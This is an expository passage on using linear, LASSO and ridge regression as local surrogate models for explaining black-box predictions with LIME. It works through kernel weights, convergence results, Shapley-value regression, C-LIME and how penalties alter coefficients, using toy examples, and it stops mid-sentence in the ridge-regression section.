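# Linear, LASSO and Ridge Regression as Local Explanation Models

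## What a local explanation model is

A local explanation model is a simple statistical model that approximates a complex machine-learning model for inputs close to a chosen input. People study the simple model to understand a prediction when they can't work out the reason from the complex model's inner workings, as with a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees. The complex model is called the black-box model because the method only sends it inputs and reads its outputs. The simple model is called the surrogate.

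*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known procedure for building a surrogate. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the paper, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton et al., 2025). LIME leaves the form of the surrogate open, but in practice it is nearly always a linear regression, which assigns one number to each part of the input and adds the numbers up.

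### One prediction, step by step

A sentiment classifier labels the one-line review "This is not bad." as positive. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this sentence to explain an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word. The details of the text version below follow *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020).

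LIME first recodes the review as interpretable features, which are features a person can recognise. Each distinct word becomes one feature, with the value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, so the original review is (1, 1, 1, 1). The explanation will be about these words, although the black-box model may work on something different, such as vectors of numbers that represent word meanings. The interpretable features are patches of similar pixels for a photograph and often ranges of values for a table, such as an age between 30 and 40.

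LIME next creates perturbed samples, usually 5,000, which are copies of the review with words deleted. For each copy, it draws a number between one and the number of distinct words, then deletes every occurrence of that many words, chosen at random. One copy might read "This bad", coded (1, 0, 0, 1). LIME then records the probability of "positive" that the black-box model gives each copy. This review's four words allow only sixteen combinations, so most of the copies are repeats. A review with thirty distinct words has about a billion combinations, and 5,000 copies cover very few of them.

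Copies that stay close to the original should count for more, so each gets a kernel weight. In the text version the weight depends only on the share of words deleted, not on which words they are. If $t$ is that share, the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$, the kernel width, is 0.25 by default. For the four-word review this gives about 0.87 to a copy with one word missing, 0.50 with two missing, 0.14 with three and almost nothing to an empty text. "This is not" and "is not bad" get the same weight, although a reader would hardly call them equally close in meaning to the original.

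LIME then fits the surrogate to the weighted samples, with the 0/1 codes as inputs and the black-box model's scores as the target. If the surrogate is linear, the user sees its coefficients, usually as a bar chart or coloured words. For the LSTM, both "not" and "bad" had positive coefficients. This looks odd for "bad", but Ribeiro and colleagues explained that only the two words together produce the positive prediction. This is an interaction, a joint effect that is not the sum of two separate effects, and a linear surrogate over single words has no term for it.

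Suppose a black-box model outputs 1 when "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise. With LIME's sampling and weights, a large sample and plain least squares, the surrogate has an intercept of −0.35 and coefficients of 0.64 each for "not" and "bad" and −0.08 each for the other two words, "This" and "is". It therefore predicts 0.77 for the full review, where the black-box model outputs 1. The surrogate identifies the two words that matter but gives each a separate effect, so it misses that the output depends on both being present.

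### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \Big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the black-box model and $\xi(x)$ is the explanation of the model's prediction for $x$. The model family $G$ is the set of surrogates the procedure may choose from, and $g$ is one candidate. The function $\pi_x$ supplies the kernel weights around $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ where those weights are large, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. "Argmin" means the result is the surrogate with the smallest total of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$.

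For the loss they use a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

in which $z$ is a perturbed sample in the form the black-box model needs, such as a text, and $z'$ is the same sample as a row of zeros and ones.

The objective does not require $g$ to be linear. The paper names linear models, decision trees and falling rule lists (ordered if-then rules, with the highest-risk cases at the top) as possible families. Complexity must be defined differently for each family, for example as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. In the made-up example, a tree of depth two that splits first on whether "not" is present and then on whether "bad" is present reproduces the black-box model exactly.

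In practice, as Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* explains, the software minimises only the loss part of the formula, and the user sets the complexity beforehand by choosing how many features the surrogate may have.

### Family, penalty and the limit on length

Writers on LIME often conflate three decisions that can be made separately. The first is the model family, which determines the form of an explanation, such as a list of weighted words, a small tree or a rule. The second is the penalty, a term added to the fitting error, which determines how the fit treats coefficients within a linear family. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, which shrinks them but usually makes none exactly zero. LASSO penalizes the sum of absolute values, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, and sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Ordinary least squares has no penalty. All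 three methods produce linear surrogates. The third decision is K, the largest number of features an explanation may show, along with a rule for choosing them.

LASSO causes much of the confusion because it can serve either as the fitting method or as the selection rule. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\Omega$ to impose a hard limit, setting it to zero for surrogates with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for all others. They use LASSO to pick K features and then refit those by least squares, so the coefficients shown to the user come from least squares. In their teaching text *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Gruber and Kopper suggest the sum of absolute coefficients as $\Omega$, which makes the surrogate itself a LASSO model. The two versions could highlight the same words but give them different weights.

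According to its documentation, the Python package LIME takes separate arguments for the regression method, the feature selection rule and the number of features. The regression method must have coefficients, which rules out an ordinary decision tree. Changing only the regression method therefore changes the penalty, while the explanation model remains linear.

A program can limit the length of an explanation in two ways. It can fit all the features and display only the largest coefficients, or it can select features first and fit only those. With K = 2 in the made-up example, the first method gives 0.64 for "not" and "bad", and the second gives 0.67. The difference can be much larger when the discarded features have real influence.

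### Fidelity, stability and sparsity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box model's outputs near the input. A common measure is the weighted R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - \bar f\big)^2}, \qquad \bar f = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i f(z_i)}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

The numerator is the surrogate's weighted squared error. The denominator is the same error for a baseline that always predicts the weighted average $\bar f$. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the made-up example, the four-word linear surrogate scores 0.79, the refitted two-word version scores 0.78, and the tree scores 1.

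Fidelity figures from different papers are seldom comparable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compute R² without kernel weights. On the same samples, the four-word surrogate's R² drops from 0.79 with the weights to 0.36 without them, largely because a quarter of the samples are empty texts, to which the kernel gives almost no weight. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, keep the weights and report a normalised squared error, for which lower is better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared error on 50,000 fresh samples within a fixed radius of the input, which is a harder test than using the samples the surrogate was fitted to.

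A high score can also be misleading. According to the documentation of ELI5, another Python explanation package, the generated samples may have been too easy, or the kernel may have been so narrow that it covers a region of no interest.

Stability is how little the explanation changes when the procedure runs again on the same input with new random samples. Stadler and colleagues note that with few samples or a badly chosen kernel width, a feature can raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability by repeating the explanation many times and averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of coefficient lists. Two lists with the same proportions score 1, even if every coefficient in one is double that in the other. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) check whether repeated runs select the same features and whether a given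 feature keeps statistically the same coefficient, and an explanation can pass either check while failing the other.

Knab and colleagues use "instability" more broadly, to include cases where a slightly different input gets a very different explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure that separately, as "regularity". The distinction is useful because a black-box model may really behave differently at two neighbouring inputs, while two runs on the same input differ only because of random sampling.

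Stability is not evidence of fidelity, because a surrogate that returned the same wrong coefficients every time would be perfectly stable. Increasing stability can even reduce fidelity. On a curve with a single input variable, Visani and colleagues found that widening the kernel made the coefficients more repeatable but worsened the R², because the straight line had to fit more of the curve.

Sparsity is simpler to check, since a linear surrogate is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero. Molnar's chapter gives an extreme example, in which a spam filter classifies the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The explanation gives "channel!" a coefficient of about 6.2 and lists the other words at zero. K is only the maximum number of features, so a surrogate with K = 10 may use fewer than ten.

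### Why LIME's authors chose linear models

Ribeiro and colleagues' framework allows any family of explanation models, but they used only sparse linear models, partly because of the audience. They thought a machine-learning practitioner might understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while a layperson would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. Because nobody can understand hundreds of weights at once, they also limited the number of features in the linear model to K.

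The rest of their case for linear models was practical. They reported that linear explanations "work quite well for multiple black-box models in our experiments". Those experiments compared LIME with other ways of finding important features, but not with a tree or rule fitted to the same samples. The results could therefore show that linear surrogates were good enough for certain tasks, but not that they were the best choice.

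*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) acknowledges that if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It proposes estimating fidelity on the perturbed samples and showing the estimate to the user. The estimate could also be used to choose among several families of explanation models for each prediction, but the paper leaves that to future work. It also calls for a comparison of families with real users. Later that year, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned to if-then rules, arguing that a linear explanation does not show how far from the input it still holds.

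Choosing by fidelity is difficult because the highest score tends to go to the most complicated candidate. A deep enough tree can match any black-box model on every combination of present and absent words, but nobody would read it. Candidates therefore have to be compared at equal complexity, and there is no obvious way to weigh one more level of a tree against one more weighted word.

Most later variants still use a linear surrogate, the original choice. Of the fifteen methods that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tabulate, including LIME and their own, ten use some form of it. Whether this is justified depends on four separate questions. The first, a mathematical one, is what a coefficient recovers when the black-box model is not linear, and how ridge or LASSO changes it. The second is whether linear surrogates find the features that matter on real data, and find the same ones on a second run.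 The third is whether trees, rules or curves gain enough fidelity to make up for whatever they lose in stability and brevity. Since the surrogate exists for a human reader, the fourth is whether people given one kind of explanation predict or correct the black-box model better than people given another.

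## Theory: why linear models are the usual choice, and what their coefficients recover

Calculus supplies the best-known argument for a linear surrogate. A straight line, or a flat plane when there are several inputs, follows any smooth function closely near a given point. For an input $x_0$ and a nearby point $x$,

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0)^\top (x - x_0),$$

where the gradient $\nabla f(x_0)$ lists the slope of $f$ in each input direction. The size of the error depends on how much the function curves. Take $f(x) = x^2$ near $x = 1$. Between $1-r$ and $1+r$, the best straight line is off by at most $r^2/2$, while the function itself moves by about $2r$ to each side. At $r = 0.1$ that is an error of 0.005 against a movement of 0.2. At $r = 1$ the error has grown to 0.5.

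Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give a general lower bound on the error of the best linear surrogate. Within a radius $r$, the error is at least a constant times $r^2$ times the size of the matrix of second derivatives. They count this against linear models because the error never reaches zero where the function curves. But as the radius shrinks, the error shrinks faster than the linear change the surrogate describes, so it hardly matters in a small enough neighbourhood. Their bound for decision trees is less favourable for smooth functions. It scales as $2^{-d/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where $d$ is the tree's depth and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of input dimensions near the point. With ten such dimensions, halving the bound takes ten more levels, or about a thousand times as many leaves.

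More seriously, a slope at one point may tell the user almost nothing about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the black-box model could be. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the model is known to be linear, one prediction and one gradient determine it completely. Adding tiny, steep ripples to the linear function makes the gradient at $x_0$ depend on the ripple there instead of the overall trend. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for such functions, and for differentiable functions in general, but become informative when slopes and curvature are small.

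The black-box model's curvature therefore has to be small across the neighbourhood the user cares about; having derivatives is not enough. But the proof concerns the exact gradient, whereas LIME fits its surrogate over a region, which averages out fluctuations much narrower than the region. Günther and colleagues also prove that a gradient can become informative when accompanied by an assurance that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. A fidelity score measured on fresh samples is a rough version of that assurance.

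### One number per feature, from one formula

Linear surrogates are also easy to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a whole class of explanations by the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

in which $z'_i$ is the 0/1 code of interpretable feature $i$. Each feature has a single coefficient $\phi_i$, whose sign gives the direction of its influence. A tree offers nothing so compact, since the effect of "bad" in a tree can depend on whether "not" is there too.

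The coefficients can be interpreted only once we define what it means for a feature to be absent. A missing image patch could be blacked out, blurred or filled with its average colour, and each choice can give different coefficients. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them alongside the result.

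The fit is also cheap. Put the 0/1 codes of the perturbed samples, plus a column of ones for the intercept, in a matrix $Z$, the kernel weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W$, and the black-box model's outputs in a vector $y$. Plain weighted least squares then has the solution

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y.$$

For a review with thirty distinct words, this means solving 31 equations in 31 unknowns, which takes almost no time compared with running the black-box model 5,000 times. The method doesn't search for a solution, so it can't stop at a second-best one. The formula also lets us work out in advance what the coefficients will be.

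### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Damien Garreau and his co-authors did this for all three common versions of LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) cover tabular data in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Mardaoui and Garreau cover text, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) cover images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. They assume that the black-box model's outputs are bounded and that the fit uses no penalty or feature selection. As the number of samples grows, the averages inside $Z^\top W Z$ and $Z^\top W y$ converge, and so do the coefficients.

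Images are the simplest case. LIME switches each patch off with probability one half, independently of the others, and by default fills it with its average colour. If the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally, the coefficient of patch $j$ converges to

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0].$$

A patch's coefficient is the average output with the patch minus the average output without it. This is because independent features don't affect one another's coefficients in a least-squares fit, and the coefficient from regressing on a single 0/1 variable is a difference of two averages.

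For tabular data, LIME by default splits each column into four ranges that hold equal shares of the data. To make a perturbed sample, it picks a range at random for each column and draws a value from it. A column's interpretable feature is 1 if this value falls in the same range as the original value. Each column whose value falls in a different range multiplies the kernel weight by the same factor, $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$. Because the weight is a product over columns, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula again reduces to a difference of averages, now weighted, for any kernel width $\nu$.

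Text is more complicated because LIME first draws how many words to delete, so a copy that contains one word is more likely to contain others. With a wide kernel and a long text, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the average output when that word is present and the mean of the same quantity over the other words.

The proofs guarantee convergence only for enormous samples. The bound for images grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width of $\nu = 0.25$. The experiments are better evidence of convergence at practical sample sizes. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on the same inputs with 5,000 samples, and the results clustered around the predicted values. The text and image papers report similar matches at the default sample sizes.

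The formulas also reveal some awkward behaviour. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one review had a negative coefficient at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. In the version for tabular data, any two inputs that fall in the same range in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the black-box model's outputs for them differ. The kernel counts how many columns have changed range but ignores how far their values have moved. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function that was flat except for one bump. Two inputs far from the bump still got a large coefficient for the column in which they lined up with it. The function was flat around both inputs, so these explanations were hardly local in the sense the calculus argument requires.

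### Linear black-box models and unused features

If the black-box model is itself linear, one might expect LIME to return its slopes. It returns each slope multiplied by a distance from some reference. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in patch $j$, $\lambda_u$ is the model's slope for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its replacement. The kernel width drops out. Suppose the black-box model simply adds up the brightness of all the pixels. Filling a patch with its average colour leaves the total unchanged, so every coefficient is zero, although the model uses every pixel. With black as the replacement, each coefficient is the total brightness of its patch.

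For text, a word's coefficient in the explanation is about 1.36 times the model's slope for that word times the word's TF-IDF value, a score that is high for words frequent in this text and rare elsewhere. The factor of 1.36 arises because the vector of TF-IDF scores is rescaled to a fixed length, so removing some words raises the scores of those that remain.

For tabular data, the multiplier is the average difference between the mean of the input's own range and the means of the other ranges. This average can be zero. For example, suppose a column is spread evenly from −10 to 10, with a slope of 1 and an input value of 1. With four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, the input falls in the third range, and the coefficient is $(10 + 5 - 5)/3 \approx 3.3$. With five ranges, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, the input falls in the middle range, and the coefficient is 0. Garreau and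 von Luxburg saw this in practice when going from four ranges to five pushed every coefficient in the explanation of a ten-column linear model close to zero. They regard it as a defect, since changing the ranges should not remove an important feature from the explanation.

In the table version, the coefficients of features that the black-box model ignores converge to exactly zero, whatever the shape of the model. If the model does not use column $j$, its average output is the same whether or not that column stays in its range, because the sampling and the weights treat the columns independently. The difference of averages is therefore zero. In text the words are not independent, so Mardaoui and Garreau guarantee only that these coefficients are small, of the order of one divided by the number of distinct words. This explains the −0.08 for "This" and "is" in the "not bad" example. An unused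 word still gets exactly zero if the model's output is a weighted sum of word indicators, since the surrogate can then match it exactly.

### AND and exclusive-or

An example with two features shows where the linear form fails. Each feature is present with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and all copies have equal weight. Suppose first that the black-box model outputs 1 only when both features are present, so $f = z_1 z_2$. The average output is 0.5 with the first feature and 0 without it, so its coefficient is 0.5. By symmetry, the second feature's coefficient is also 0.5, and the intercept is −0.25.

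| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | AND | Linear fit | Exclusive-or | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The linear fit for AND is off by 0.25 on every input, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the output is 3/16, which gives an R² of 2/3. As in the "not bad" example, the fit still picks out the right features. Garreau and Mardaoui found the general pattern with a detector that fires only when a whole shape is lit up. If the shape covers $p$ patches and the kernel is wide, each patch gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With five patches, each coefficient would be about 0.06, even though removing any one patch switches the detector off.

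Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is present. The average output is 0.5 with or without either feature, so both coefficients and R² are 0. Yet for an input that contains both features, removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. A user who saw only the coefficients would conclude that neither feature matters. If the software also showed R², the user could see that the linear model fits poorly. More samples would not help, because the fit already uses all four combinations.

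### When removing a word is not a small step

Exclusive-or is consistent with the calculus argument, because that argument requires arbitrarily small steps and an on/off feature can only change all at once. For example, removing "not" from "not bad" is the smallest change available, and it can reverse the prediction.

The nearest equivalent of a tiny neighbourhood is a kernel so narrow that only the original input and the copies with one feature missing count. With $M$ features, a linear surrogate then always fits perfectly, because it has $M+1$ parameters (including the intercept) and only $M+1$ distinct points to fit. Each coefficient is the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. For an input with two features, both present, the coefficients are 1 and 1 for AND, and −1 and −1 for exclusive-or. These surrogates are wrong for the copy with both features missing, where they predict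 −1 for AND and 2 for exclusive-or, although the true output is 0 in both cases.

LIME's altered copies are usually far from the input. A copy of a text loses about half of its distinct words on average. In Garreau and Mardaoui's example image, which has 72 patches, a typical copy loses between 28 and 44. A run of 1,000 samples would usually contain no altered copy with fewer than a quarter of the patches missing. The kernel can't correct for this because it can only reweight the copies that were sampled. The surrogate for such an image therefore mostly describes how the black-box model behaves when about half of the patches are missing.

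Garreau and Mardaoui recorded the predictions of InceptionV3, an image classifier, along a straight line from a photograph to a version with every patch replaced. The output was far from linear along this path, and near the photograph it could be so flat that the gradient carried almost no information. They therefore averaged the gradient along the whole path, a technique called integrated gradients, and added up the results within each patch. For a network with one hidden layer, the top five patches by this measure were almost always LIME's top five, with an overlap of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. For InceptionV3 the overlap was 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for patches chosen at random. Even for a large network, LIME's coefficients are somewhat related to the gradient when it is averaged along a path that extends far from the input.

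On/off features can also miss an effect entirely. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives the example of a sine wave that is zero both at the feature's original value and at 0, the value that replaces it when the feature is switched off. Switching the feature off doesn't change the output, so its coefficient is zero, however much the output varies between those two values.

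### Shapley values from a weighted regression

The same linear form can produce quite different explanations if the weights change. The best-known case is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee designed to return Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the $M$ features, and $v(S)$ is the black-box model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output when it joins, taken over all orders in which the features could arrive:

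$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive attributions with three properties. They sum to the black-box model's output, they give nothing to features missing from the input, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also prove that weighted least squares, without a penalty, gives exactly these values if a copy with $s$ features present has the weight

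$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

The reason takes a few steps. The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full copy, so the surrogate has to match both. This fixes $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and makes the other coefficients sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, where $N$ is the set of all features. Next, minimise the weighted squared error over the remaining copies under that constraint, and subtract the condition for feature $k$ from the condition for feature $i$. Copies that contain both features cancel, and copies that contain neither never enter. What remains is

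$$\phi_i - \phi_k = \frac{M}{M-1} \sum_{T \not\ni i,k} \pi(|T|+1)\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{k\})\big].$$

With the weight above, the factor in front of each bracket becomes $|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!/(M-1)!$. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $k$ from the one for $i$ gives the same factor. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same pairwise differences and the same total, so they are equal.

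These weights are not local. With four features, copies with one or three features present weigh 0.25 and copies with two weigh 0.125, so a nearly empty text counts as much as a nearly complete one. For the "not bad" classifier, the regression gives 0.5 each to "not" and "bad" and 0 to "This" and "is". These values sum to the model's output of 1, which LIME's surrogate did not match. For exclusive-or with both features present, the Shapley values are still 0 and 0, because each feature raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second. Reweighting the copies can't make the surrogate represent this interaction, since it has no term for the pair.

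### Continuous LIME and SmoothGrad

For numerical tabular data, the linear model can use the input values directly instead of on/off features. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a version of LIME that does this, called C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value and fits ordinary least squares to the black-box model's outputs, without grouping values into ranges or using kernel weights or a penalty. They compare it with SmoothGrad, which averages the black-box model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

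C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer with enough samples. For independent inputs, the least-squares slope is a covariance divided by a variance, here $\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$, where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, shows that this ratio equals the average slope of $f$ in direction $i$, which SmoothGrad computes. C-LIME therefore recovers an averaged gradient from the model's outputs alone.

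The calculus argument works as intended in this setting. The coefficients approach the true gradient as the noise shrinks, and they equal the black-box model's slopes if that model is linear. For a nonlinear model, they can still depend on the noise level $\sigma$. For example, the true slope of $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$ is 3, but C-LIME's coefficient is $3(1 + \sigma^2)$, which is 3.03 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and 6 when $\sigma = 1$.

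Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the explanation can't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Its rate of change is at most the model's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$, so wider noise gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee applies to the large-sample limit, and not to standard LIME for tables, where an explanation can jump as an input crosses from one range into the next.

### Many methods, one approximation

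Han and colleagues unify these results by showing that eight popular methods all approximate the black-box model with a linear function. The methods differ only in how they make the copies and what the linear function has to match.

| Method | How it changes the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches features off, favouring copies near the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
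| Occlusion | tests one feature at a time | outputs |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds vanishingly small noise | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | gradients |

This explains why methods that all report "feature importance" can disagree about the same prediction even when none contains an error. When Han and colleagues explained a linear regression of life expectancy, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the model's slopes, while LIME and KernelSHAP returned the slopes multiplied by the input values. The slopes measure how fast the output would change as a feature changes, and the products measure how much the feature contributes compared with its absence.

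They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. It states that for any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case error that any member of the model family $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. This is because the explanation is itself a member of $\mathcal{G}$, so its error must be at least that large at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input. For example, the narrow-kernel surrogate for AND has no error on three input combinations and an error of 1 on the fourth.

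The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from the input and of no interest. The theorem also holds for every other model family, including trees and rules, so it gives no reason to prefer or avoid linear models. In practice, the choice of neighbourhood can decide which method performs better in a test. On a neural network for the same life-expectancy data, LIME and KernelSHAP were better at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zeros, while the two noise-based gradient methods were better when it added Gaussian noise.

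### Suppressor variables

The weights of a linear model can also mislead even when the model is exactly right, as Haufe and colleagues argued about brain-imaging data. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus background noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. The best prediction of the signal is the first reading minus the second, so the second sensor gets a weight of −1 even though its reading is uncorrelated with the signal. Such an input is called a suppressor variable because it cancels noise in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can also give suppressors non-zero importance, and its title calls such attributions false positives.

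The usual defence of a surrogate is that it describes the black-box model, not the world. The model in the example does subtract the second sensor's reading, so a coefficient of zero would be wrong. This defence is enough for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model depends on, or what would happen if the second sensor failed. It doesn't help a doctor who misreads the −1 as a sign that activity at the second sensor is linked to a weaker brain signal. Another type of surrogate wouldn't help either, since a tree fitted to the same outputs would also have to split on the second sensor.

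Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME for tabular data samples each column separately, so the perturbed samples don't preserve the relationship between two columns that always move together in the data. In the sensor example, LIME would pair a high noise reading at one sensor with a low one at the other, a combination the real equipment might never produce. So even when the coefficients are read only as a description of the black-box model, they partly describe its behaviour on inputs that were absent from its training data and may never occur in use.

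## Theory: how least squares, ridge regression and LASSO treat the same samples

The formulas for LIME's coefficients assume plain least squares. Adding a penalty changes the coefficients, even with the same perturbed samples and black-box outputs. A user who sees only a bar chart of the coefficients can't tell how much of it reflects the black-box model rather than the penalty.

### Three objectives

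Let $y_i$ be the black-box model's output for copy $i$, $\pi_i$ the copy's weight and $z'_{ij}$ its 0/1 code for feature $j$. For a linear surrogate, LIME's weighted squared error is then

$$E(w) = \sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z'_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The three methods differ in what they add to it:

$$\text{least squares: } \min_w E(w) \qquad \text{ridge: } \min_w E(w) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2 \qquad \text{LASSO: } \min_w E(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

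$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and at $\lambda = 0$ both penalised methods reduce to least squares. The intercept $w_0$ is normally not penalised. The kernel weights multiply the errors but not the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ has a stronger effect when the weights are smaller. Ridge and LASSO values of $\lambda$ are not comparable, because the ridge penalty uses squared coefficients and the LASSO penalty uses their absolute values. Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the error, which halves the $\lambda$ needed for the same effect.

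The differences can be seen in a made-up photograph of a dog on a lawn, divided into three patches: the dog's head, its body and the lawn. The black-box model gives "dog" a score of 0.24 when all three are masked. The head adds 0.40, the body 0.10 and the lawn 0.02, so the full photograph scores 0.76. Suppose LIME makes 1,000 equally weighted copies, 125 for each of the eight combinations of masked and unmasked patches. Each patch is then present in half the copies, and no two patches are correlated.

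After subtracting its mean, each feature is +0.5 or −0.5 in every copy, so its squares add up to $1{,}000 \times 0.25 = 250$. Because the patches are uncorrelated, the error separates into one term per coefficient:

$$E(w) = \text{constant} + 250 \sum_j (w_j - b_j)^2,$$

where $b_j$ is the least-squares coefficient. Least squares sets each $w_j$ to $b_j$ and recovers 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02. Ridge minimises $250(w_j - b_j)^2 + \lambda w_j^2$, which gives

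$$w_j = \frac{250}{250 + \lambda}\, b_j.$$

At $\lambda = 250$ this halves every coefficient, to 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01.

### Ridge regression

This example doesn't need a ridge penalty. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) deals with regressions whose inputs are strongly correlated. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their coefficients well but the difference poorly. Coefficients of 10 and −9 may then fit almost as well as 0.5 and 0.5, and a little noise can determine which pair fits best.

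Hoerl and Kennard measured the error in the coefficients by the expected squared distance between their estimated and true values. For least squares this is $\sigma^2 \sum_i 1/d_i^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $d_i^2$ is the total squared spread of the samples along their $i$-th principal direction, a combination of features that is uncorrelated with the other such combinations. For two uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1, the sum is $1 + 1 = 2$. If their correlation is 0.99, the values of $d_i^2$ are 1.99 and 0.01, and the sum is about 100, fifty times as large.

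Engineers could still use such an equation for prediction, but they would have to be warned not to interpret its individual slopes, and Hoerl and Kennard called this warning "a useless caution in practice". The warning would be even more useless for a local surrogate, because people fit one to read its individual coefficients.

Their remedy was to add a positive number to the diagonal of the matrix that least squares inverts. If $X$ holds the features after subtracting their means, and all copies have equal weight, the ridge coefficients are

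$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Along each principal direction, this multiplies the least-squares solution by

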